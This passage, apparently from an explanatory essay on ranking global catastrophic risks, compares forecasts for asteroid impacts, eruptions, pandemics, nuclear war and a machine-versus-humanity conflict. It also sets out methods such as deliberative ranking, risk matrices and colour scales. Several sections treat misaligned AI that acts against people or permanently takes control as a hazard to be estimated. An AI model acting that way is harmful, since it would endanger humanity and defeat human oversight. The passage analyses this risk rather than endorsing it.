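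Experts are subject to these effects too. The forecasters in Istanbul were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Someone who studies takeover scenarios every day knows many detailed stories, which could make a takeover seem more likely than the arguments justify. A researcher who has spent twenty years with software that never resisted anyone may find it hard to imagine software that does, and so may underestimate the risk.

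### When dread is a reason

Slovic argues that the public's view of risk contains wisdom as well as error, and he disagrees with experts who treat it as just ignorance. People consider things that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether those in danger agreed to it, whether they can control it and whether it threatens future generations. A voter who rates nuclear power as riskier than swimming may know that more people drown but object to a danger that somebody else imposed on her.

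The same objection applies to AI, whose risks fall on people who never agreed to them. A ranking should keep this concern even as it removes mistakes about probability. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, since a person who says "AI frightens me most" may be expressing either.

One way to test whether a ranking rests on a factual error is to correct the facts and see what changes. Suppose someone ranks machine conflict above natural pandemics because he believes that AI systems have already killed thousands of people on their own initiative. If he learns that they haven't and moves AI down, his ranking rested on an error. If he already knew this and ranks AI first because a few companies are making the decision for everyone, death tolls can't show that he is wrong. He is using a different criterion, which the list should identify.

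Another way to check for this distortion is to hide the hazards' names. Half of a group could rank "AI conflict" and "supervolcanic eruption", while the other half ranks "hazard A" and "hazard B" with the same probabilities, death tolls and causes. The descriptions would state whether people created each hazard and whether individuals can avoid it, so participants could still consider those factors. If the AI hazard ranked higher only when people saw its name, the extra concern would come from associations with the name. Neither method is perfect, because people can easily find respectable reasons for a fear they already have.

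Any extra concern about deaths caused by people should count only once. Suppose a panellist believes the chance of a machine conflict is 1% but writes 3% because she is angry with the AI companies. She then also gives deaths caused by people twice the weight of deaths caused by nature. Her AI entry is now six times what expected deaths alone would give, although her values justify only a doubling.

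Warning people about these biases doesn't seem to work. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that vivid memories and publicity distort estimates, and asked them to avoid the error. They did no better overall than students who weren't warned. The team then showed another 29 students wrong answers from the earlier study, explained the likely causes and asked them to improve the answers. About 54% of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52% among students who got no explanation. Asking a panel to forget about films before it ranks AI would probably have similarly little effect.

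### Ranking in stages

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more demanding procedure, the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks. A 1987 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that officials too often looked at environmental dangers one at a time and reacted to political perceptions instead of the actual risk. The method compares a whole set of hazards in a fixed sequence:

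1. The organisers choose the hazards, usually between 6 and 14, because longer lists confuse participants.
2. They choose the attributes that will describe every hazard, such as average deaths per year, the worst possible death toll, economic damage and whether individuals can control their exposure.
3. They write a four-page sheet on each hazard. The first page has a table of the attributes, with low, best and high estimates where the data allow. The other pages explain how the hazard does harm, who is exposed and what people already do about it.
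4. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the hazards privately.
5. Each participant ranks the attributes by importance. The organisers use the answers to calculate a second ranking of the hazards, and the participant considers why it differs from the first and revises the list.
6. The group discusses the hazards and agrees on a joint ranking. Members have to give reasons for putting one hazard above another.
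7. Each participant makes a final ranking in private and is free to disagree with the group.

The sheets give a heat wave as much space as a bomb, which reduces the advantage of threats that are easier to remember. The calculated ranking exposes inconsistencies. If someone says deaths matter most but has ranked tornadoes above influenza, the calculation will reverse the two, and the person has to decide which judgement to keep. Values such as control have their own rows in the table, so participants don't need to express them by exaggerating a probability.

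Researchers first tried the method on health and safety risks at a school, then on risks to the natural environment, and later in the United Arab Emirates and China. They measured agreement by the average correlation between participants' rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Agreement rose from 0.59 to 0.86 in an early test, from 0.39 to 0.87 in the test that added environmental risks, and from 0.29 to 0.70 in China. Participants generally said they were satisfied with the results.

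Agreement and satisfaction aren't accuracy, since a group can agree on something false. The method can only be as good as its sheets.

### Hurricanes and terrorists

In autumn 2012, researchers applied the method to ten hazards that concern the US Department of Homeland Security. They reviewed more than 400 reports and publications and described each hazard by 17 attributes. Twenty-six members of the public then each spent five to six hours in one of three workshops, in Pittsburgh or Santa Monica.

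| Hazard | Rank by expected deaths | Rank by average of final private rankings | Highest and lowest rank from the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Hurricanes | tied for 4 | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Tornadoes | tied for 4 | 4 | 4 and 6 |
| Terrorist nuclear explosion | 2 | 5 | 1 and 6 |
| Terrorist bombing | 7 | 6 | 5 and 7 |
| Toxic chemical accident | 8 | 7 | 5 and 8 |
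| Oil spill | 9 | 8 | 7 and 8 |
| Anthrax attack | 6 | 9 | 9 and 10 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 10 | 10 | 9 and 10 |

The four natural hazards came first, but in a strategic review by the department, four of the six main drivers of risk had concerned terrorism and one had concerned natural disasters.

Dread doesn't seem to have moved terrorism up the list. Participants ranked a terrorist nuclear explosion fifth, although it came second by expected deaths, and they ranked anthrax three places lower than expected deaths alone would put it. Bombings were the only terrorist hazard they moved up, by one place. Participants did take some of Slovic's qualities into account, since 69% said they had considered whether a hazard was natural or human-made, but they gave most weight to deaths and serious injuries.

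Average agreement rose in all three groups, from 0.29 to 0.77, from 0.44 to 0.54 and from 0.15 to 0.54, although the small rise in the second group could have been due to chance. Social pressure may explain some of the increase, because people's final rankings were closer to the group's list than to their own first attempts. But those first attempts still clearly influenced the final rankings, and participants rated the workshops 5.2 out of 6 on average for encouraging different opinions.

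Hurricane Sandy struck the United States between the first and second workshops, so the researchers could look for the effect of a fresh memory. Concern about hurricanes did not rise by a statistically significant amount. With only 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers recruited participants through online advertisements and school parent groups, so the sample doesn't represent the country.

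The method worked least well on the terrorist nuclear explosion. One group ranked it first and another sixth, and individual rankings were scattered across the whole list. Some participants argued that only a state had ever used nuclear weapons in war. Others replied that weapons keep advancing and that terrorists would eventually get one. Participants couldn't settle the argument from the sheet because its estimates for this hazard had the widest range of all ten.

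That is the threat on the list most like a machine conflict. Neither has happened, both involve an opponent that makes choices, and people disagree about them mainly because they disagree about how probable they are. Participants in a workshop on the five threats would probably rank asteroids and eruptions fairly consistently but differ widely on where to place AI.

### What a sheet on AI would need

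None of these tests included a machine conflict, so they don't show whether the method would reduce the influence of films on judgements about AI, or bring the public and the experts closer together. The first obstacle would be filling in the sheet. Here are five of the attributes from the 2012 study, with entries for an asteroid and an AI conflict:

| Attribute | Asteroid wider than 1 km | Machine-versus-humanity conflict |
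|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | About 7, if one impact in ten kills a tenth of humanity | 400,000 (superforecasters) to 3 million (AI experts) |
| Greatest number of deaths in one event | Possibly everyone | Possibly everyone |
| Natural or human-caused | Natural | Human-caused |
| Individuals' control over their exposure | Almost none | Almost none |
| Scientific understanding | Good for frequency, weaker for deaths | Poor |

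The AI figures spread the expected deaths from extinction evenly from 2022 to 2100. They are too high for this entry to the extent that the forecasters were also thinking of human misuse, and too low because they leave out conflicts that some people would survive. If only one figure were printed as the best estimate, whoever prepares the sheet would be making the most important judgement before the workshop began.

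The 17 attributes also do not cover a permanent loss of control that kills nobody. The nearest, "Disruption of government services", was meant for storms and attacks. A sheet on AI would need another row, perhaps for whether survivors could ever undo the outcome, and the organisers would have to fill in that row for every other hazard too.

The pages that explain how a hazard does harm need the same care. A single dramatic account of a takeover would lead readers to commit the conjunction fallacy again, while a vague paragraph might make the danger seem unreal. The organisers could briefly describe several ways a takeover could happen, including a gradual one, and do the same for the eruption and the nuclear war.

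Organisers could test these choices by giving groups different versions of the AI sheet. Each version would show either the superforecasters' estimate or the AI experts' estimate, and would either name the hazard or leave it unnamed. Participants would be responding to the forecast if the AI conflict moved up the ranking only with the higher estimate. If it moved up whenever it was named, regardless of the estimate, they would be responding to what they already felt about AI.

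## Reporting how firm the order is

If a panel prints the five threats as a list numbered from 1 to 5, every step in the list looks equally firm, although the estimates behind the steps vary greatly in quality. Astronomers know the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre to within about 7%, and geologists know the rate of super-eruptions to within a factor of about three. On AI, the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study finished with a median of 0.12% and the concerned participants with a median of 20%, more than 160 times as high.

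A poorly understood threat can still have a secure place in the order if its estimate is far enough from the others. If two threats are estimated at 1% and 3%, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the true values could be 2% and 1.5%, so the order may be wrong. But if one threat is estimated at 0.001%, to within a factor of two, and another at 2%, to within a factor of a hundred, the first is at most 0.002% and the second at least 0.02%, so the order holds.

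Two estimates can change places in the ranking only if the ratio between them is smaller than the product of their possible errors. Ord thinks each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. If the larger of two figures were three times too high and the smaller three times too low, a ninefold gap between them would disappear.

### Ranges, tiers and partial orders

An author can print a low and a high estimate beside each threat, but these ranges may measure different things. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament announcement thought its 95% intervals for total extinction risk looked narrow, since the superforecasters' upper limit was only twice the lower one. Another explained that the interval showed how precisely the study had measured the median forecaster's opinion, and left out each forecaster's own uncertainty. Recruiting four times as many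 people would roughly halve the interval's width without adding any knowledge about extinction. The geologists' interval for super-eruptions, 5,200 to 48,000 years, reflects uncertainty about how often they occur. A reader who compared the widths of the two intervals might wrongly conclude that extinction risk is better understood than the risk of super-eruptions.

Individual answers vary far more widely than these intervals. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, seven of 163 participants gave AI exactly zero chance of causing extinction by 2100, and ten of 161 said the same of nuclear weapons. By contrast, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38 to 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad.

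Tiers, such as "high", "medium" and "low", avoid ranking threats that are nearly equal. But threats estimated at 0.09% and 0.11% can end up in different tiers if a boundary falls between them. Tiers also suit AI badly, because estimates for AI span several tiers and placing it in any one of them hides the disagreement.

A *partial order* lists only the comparisons that hold and leaves the other pairs unranked. It might put both AI and nuclear war above asteroid impacts without ranking them against each other. This lets an author report firm comparisons without inventing answers for the doubtful ones. But it doesn't show how large the gaps are, and an official who has to divide a budget may find the unranked pairs frustrating. Printing ranges beside the order would supply most of the missing information.

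### Risk matrices

Many governments and companies instead use a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The colour of each cell shows its priority, usually from green to red. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices for keeping a workshop on track and presenting complex results concisely, but also lists the faults Cox described. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards and can give the same rating to very different risks.

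A made-up matrix shows both faults. For likelihood, a probability below 1% scores 1, from 1% to 10% scores 2, and above 10% scores 3. For severity, fewer than 100 million deaths scores 1, from 100 million to a billion scores 2, and more than a billion scores 3. The matrix multiplies the two scores.

| Hazard | Chance and deaths | Matrix score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% chance of 8 billion | 1 × 3 = 3 | 72 million |
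| B | 1.1% chance of 110 million | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1.2 million |
| C | 9% chance of 900 million | 2 × 2 = 4 | 81 million |

B ranks above A, although A's expected death toll is about 60 times higher. B also ties with C, whose toll is 67 times higher.

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when the more likely hazards are less severe, and that in such cases they can be less reliable than choosing at random. Global threats often follow this pattern. For example, a pandemic that kills one person in a hundred is far more likely than a disaster that kills everyone.

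Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains to project managers how to design a matrix that avoids the worst errors. At a minimum, every hazard in a red cell should be a larger risk than every hazard in a green one. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green cell. Two hazards on either side of that edge could have almost the same likelihood and severity, and the one in the green cell could be slightly worse.

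*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the cells of a risk matrix with numerical ranges and probability distributions. This works well for asteroids and eruptions. For AI, a single smooth distribution could make a dispute between two groups look like measurement error. The midpoint between 0.12% and 20% on a logarithmic scale is about 1.5%, which was neither group's view.

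### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these formats depend on the estimates put into them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The probability of the catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

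where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a study calculates a risk of 1 in a million. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and in that case the risk would be 1 in 100. The first term is just under 1 in a million and the second is 10 in a million, so the total is about 11 in a million. More than nine tenths of the risk comes from the chance that the study is wrong.

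Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model, that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

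An argument can fail because of a flaw in its theory, its model or its calculations. For an asteroid, the theory is gravity, the model includes the measured orbit and the planets that affect it, and the calculation turns these into a probability of impact. If each part has a 99% chance of being adequate, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 97% chance of being adequate.

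One published estimate of AI risk seems to have been miscalculated or miscopied. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate as 0.0005%, a hundred times lower than the 0.05% in Aird's database. As a decimal, 0.05% is 0.0005, so somebody probably added a percent sign without converting the number. The lower figure would put extinction from AI below the 0.0043% that superforecasters gave for impacts, eruptions and similar natural events.

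The correction changes extremely small probabilities the most. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10^−40. If the underlying physics had a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and the risk of disaster in that case were one in a million, the total risk would be 10^−15, and the original figure would add almost nothing to it.

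Ord and colleagues point out that when a calculated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so a flawed argument is more likely to understate the risk. They agree that, in general, a flawed argument could just as easily overstate it. They answer the complaint that no argument can ever remove the doubt by noting that a second, independent argument makes it less likely that both are wrong.

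### What the correction does to each threat

There is such a second argument for asteroids. If one in ten impacts by asteroids wider than one kilometre would kill a tenth of humanity, the surveys imply a risk of about 1 in 1.2 million per century. If the surveys were badly wrong, the long-term average rate of impacts would still give a risk of only about 1 in 60,000. A 10% chance of such an error raises the total risk to only 1 in 410,000. Under the harsher assumptions of the earlier example, the risk would be 11 in a million, still about 1,900 times smaller than the superforecasters' estimate for an AI catastrophe.

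The argument from humanity's long survival is more open to doubt. If one accepts the two-million-year record, the risk of extinction from natural causes is at most about 1 in 8,700 (0.011%) per century, but Baum gives reasons to doubt that the record applies to modern society. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, and the risk in that case is 1 in 100, the corrected figure is about 0.11%, about ten times the original. That is still below the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI but above their 0.074% for nuclear war.

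Estimates for AI usually start much higher. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI "very far from tiny". Ord and colleagues note that the correction might move a 10% estimate only to 10.001%, but that assumes the argument is almost certainly sound, which nobody can say of an argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Suppose an argument gives a 2% risk and has an even chance of being wrong. If the risk is 0.1% when the argument is wrong, the total is about 1%, but if it is 10%, the total is 6%. Without knowing how the argument fails, one can't say whether to raise or lower the estimate.

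The correction matters more for confident sceptics. If a sceptic calculates a 0.1% risk but has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 10%, the total risk is about 1.1%, eleven times the original estimate. The sceptic needs good evidence for the low estimate and good reason to think that it omits no important route to disaster.

The formula applies to calculations, such as Carlsmith's multiplied steps, but not automatically to forecasts. A careful forecaster who writes 2% may already have allowed for being wrong, so correcting the figure could count the same doubt twice.

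### Which pairs keep their order

A simple way to test the five-threat list is to swap one group's estimates from the 2022 tournament for another's and see which pairs change places. The specialists' column below uses the AI experts' median for AI (12%), the nuclear experts' median for nuclear war (8%), and the biology experts' median for natural pandemics (0.85%, as given by Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*). For impacts and eruptions, both columns use the superforecasters' figure of 0.05% for non-anthropogenic causes other than disease.

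These are the results for a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

| Pair | Superforecasters | Specialists | What would reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and impacts or eruptions | AI higher, 43 to 1 | AI higher, 240 to 1 | An AI estimate below 0.05% |
| AI and nuclear war | Nuclear war higher, 1.9 to 1 | AI higher, 1.5 to 1 | Asking the other group |
| AI and natural pandemic | AI higher, 2.1 to 1 | AI higher, 14 to 1 | Removing misuse and accidents from the AI figure |
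| Nuclear war and natural pandemic | Nuclear war higher, 4 to 1 | Nuclear war higher, 9 to 1 | Evidence that deadly pandemics are several times likelier |

AI ranks above impacts and eruptions in both groups, and the geological record makes it hard to raise the natural risks enough to reverse this order. At the highest rate in the geologists' range, the chance of a super-eruption by 2100 is about 1.4%. Even if every super-eruption killed a tenth of humanity, the risk would be below the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI. For smaller eruptions, of magnitude 7, Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, cite estimates of one every 780 or 1,200 years. At those rates, between about a fifth and a third of them would have to kill a tenth of humanity to match the AI figure, and at the lower rate from polar ice about three quarters would. Noy and Uher describe famine and disease after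 the eruptions of 1257 and 1815, but nothing on that scale.

Whether AI or nuclear war ranks higher depends on who is asked and what period the forecast covers. The roughly 4 to 8% for AI implied by the 2026 expert panel doesn't settle the order, because it overlaps the nuclear estimates. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5%, fifty times their figure for AI. The AI experts' figure for AI, 0.35%, was also below the superforecasters' nuclear figure.

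Both groups put AI above natural pandemics, but the superforecasters' margin is small. Their 2.13% covers AI in general. If only half of it concerns machines that act against people, the machine-conflict entry falls to about 1.1%, almost the same as pandemics. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median answer was a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill a billion people by 2100, and the same chance that a superintelligent AI would.

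The gaps widen for extinction. Both columns use the superforecasters' figures for natural pandemics and for impacts or eruptions:

| Pair | Superforecasters | Specialists | What would reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and impacts or eruptions | AI higher, 88 to 1 | AI higher, 700 to 1 | An AI estimate below 0.0043% |
| AI and nuclear war | AI higher, 5.1 to 1 | AI higher, 5.5 to 1 | An AI estimate about a fifth as high, or evidence that almost nobody could survive a nuclear winter |
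| AI and natural pandemic | AI higher, 210 to 1 | AI higher, 1,700 to 1 | Evidence that one disease could reach and kill almost everyone |

The AI experts gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction, and the nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 0.55%. Each figure is more than seven times the superforecasters', but the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is almost the same for experts and superforecasters.

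Other evidence favours putting AI above nuclear war here. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has modelled nuclear winter, put the chance of human extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 if a war sends 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. By his estimate, the risk would be at most 0.01% even if such a war were certain. The correction applies to low figures like this one. If Oman's reasoning had a 1% chance of being wrong, and extinction had a 5% chance in that case, the total would be about 0.06%, which is still below 0.38%.

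The order could change if AI estimates fell. The superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI, just above the 0.074% that all superforecasters gave for nuclear war. But this group tended to give lower estimates for every risk, so its nuclear estimate was probably lower too.

Natural pandemics and the other natural hazards should share a place on the extinction list. The superforecasters' estimates for the two differ by a factor of only 2.4, and Ord gives natural pandemics and eruptions the same probability. Even the wide gap between AI and natural events depends on the end date. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters ranked AI below natural events, at 0.0001% against 0.0004%.

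The tournament combined impacts and eruptions, so its results don't show which is the greater risk. The physical record shows that eruptions are the greater risk of catastrophe under any plausible assumption about deaths. Leaving comets aside, the risk from eruptions would be about seven times higher even if only one super-eruption in a hundred killed a tenth of humanity, while every impact by an asteroid wider than one kilometre did. The two can't be ranked this way for extinction, because nobody knows whether an eruption could cause it.

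Medians can also rank two threats differently from most forecasters. Suppose three forecasters give AI 1%, 3% and 10%, and give nuclear war 2%, 4% and 0.5% respectively. AI ranks first by median, 3% to 2%, although two of the three put nuclear war higher. The risk of a misleading order grows when different people supply the two medians, as in the specialists' column. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear weapons, so part of the difference between groups may reflect general pessimism. Organisers could avoid both problems by publishing, for each pair of threats, the share of forecasters who rated one above the other.

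### RAND's assessment without a ranking

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND carried it out in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). They covered AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, but chose not to centre the comparison on probabilities.

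They had two reasons. For several threats there was so little evidence that they would have had low confidence in any probability, even one from a structured survey of experts. The threats also arise in very different ways, so comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they asked how each threat could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. Harm included deaths, damage to ecosystems, social breakdown and a loss of human capabilities such as control over one's surroundings.

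The last category is useful for AI because it can include a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. Willis and colleagues could record that outcome as a loss of capability, but it would not meet the law's definition of existential risk, which covers only human extinction (quoted in Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*).

They gave numbers where they had them, such as about one super-eruption every 15,000 years. They reported that estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%, and called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. They warned that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean the probability is low.

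Their summary chart plots the threats by the quality of the evidence and the geographic extent of the harm. It has separate entries for misaligned general AI and for AI's effects on other risks, which avoids one common source of double counting. Neither axis shows likelihood, although the chart looks like a risk matrix. A threat with good evidence and worldwide effects therefore isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

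This chart helps a government choose what kind of work to do. Willis and colleagues advise drawing up plans where the evidence is good enough, funding research where it could reduce the uncertainty, and keeping plans flexible where it couldn't. The chart is less useful for dividing a budget. Willis and colleagues are also more cautious than they need to be. By their own figures, an object three kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 10 million years, or 1 chance in 100,000 per century. To rank an AI catastrophe higher, one only has to think it more likely than that, which is a much easier judgement than choosing between 2% and 12%.

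### A colour scale

Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, sort threats into six colours. They based the idea on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is. Each colour corresponds to a range of probabilities for human extinction over the next hundred years:

| Colour | Probability | Example |
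|---|---|---|
| Purple | Imminent | A crisis about to become a world war |
| Red | 10–100% | AI |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption, natural pandemic |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Asteroid impact |
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becoming a red giant |

Most of the bands span a factor of a hundred, so a moderate error will often leave the colour unchanged. Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that a government would respond much the same way to a 5% risk as to a 25% one, although those figures have different colours on their scale.

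A colour need not come from a probability. Under this scheme, people can agree on red for AI even if nobody can estimate the risk, and they can adjust a colour for severity or urgency. A second table puts the chance of a disaster from misaligned AI between 1% and 10%, the same band as nuclear war and natural pandemics, so AI would be orange on probability alone. The three differ in severity in that table, with misaligned AI expected to destroy all life on Earth, nuclear war to end civilisation, and a natural pandemic to kill more than a billion people.

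The tournament's medians also fall below the red band, which only estimates as high as Ord's reach. AI would be orange at both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Nuclear war would be yellow at the superforecasters' 0.074% and orange at the nuclear experts' 0.55%.

Their reason for placing eruptions above asteroids is also out of date. They say the Toba eruption probably came close to wiping out humanity, but more recent evidence makes that unlikely. The order may still be right, but a reader can't tell from the colours that one of the arguments for it has failed.

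### Four hazards and three sources

Noy and Uher compare solar storms, supervolcanic eruptions, pandemics and misaligned AI. They conclude that AI most likely poses the highest catastrophic and existential risk of the four, but is also the hardest to predict. These conclusions are compatible, because a threat can be poorly understood and still be clearly larger than another.

The sources cited for AI's first place are Ord's estimates, the 2008 conference survey, and Turchin and Denkenberger's colour scale. All three agree, but the scale and the survey add little to Ord's judgement. The scale summarises existing opinion, and its red rating for AI doesn't require a calculation. Turchin and Denkenberger give the survey's 19% chance of human extinction this century as an example of meaningless precision. If all three sources rely on similar arguments about superintelligence, a flaw in those arguments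 could undermine all of them.

The survey also supports only half of the conclusion, because it ranks AI first for extinction but not for catastrophe. Its estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 5% from AI and 2% from an engineered pandemic. For a disaster that kills a billion people, they were 5% for AI and 10% for engineered pandemics, which Noy and Uher count among their four hazards. The tournament's superforecasters did put AI above engineered pathogens on both measures.

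Noy and Uher leave out nuclear war and asteroids and say that others should question their choice. A reader who remembers only that AI ranked first might wrongly assume that it ranked above nuclear war. The Lancet Commission's list includes nuclear war but omits asteroids and eruptions, so ranking first means something different on each list.

### Questions to ask of a ranking

- Which threats did the author leave out, and could any of them have come first?
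- How many times larger is each estimate than the next one down? Could errors in the two close that gap?
- What does each range measure: uncertainty about the event, disagreement between people, or the precision of a median?
- Does each pair keep its order with another group's estimates, a different threshold of harm or an earlier end date?
- If a probability is extremely small, how large would the risk be if the argument for it were wrong? Does any independent evidence set a limit?
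- Did the same people estimate every threat? If so, how many of them put each threat above the next?
- If several sources agree, did they reach their estimates separately or borrow from one another?
- If the ranking uses colours or scores, what number stands behind each, and would a small change move a threat into another category?
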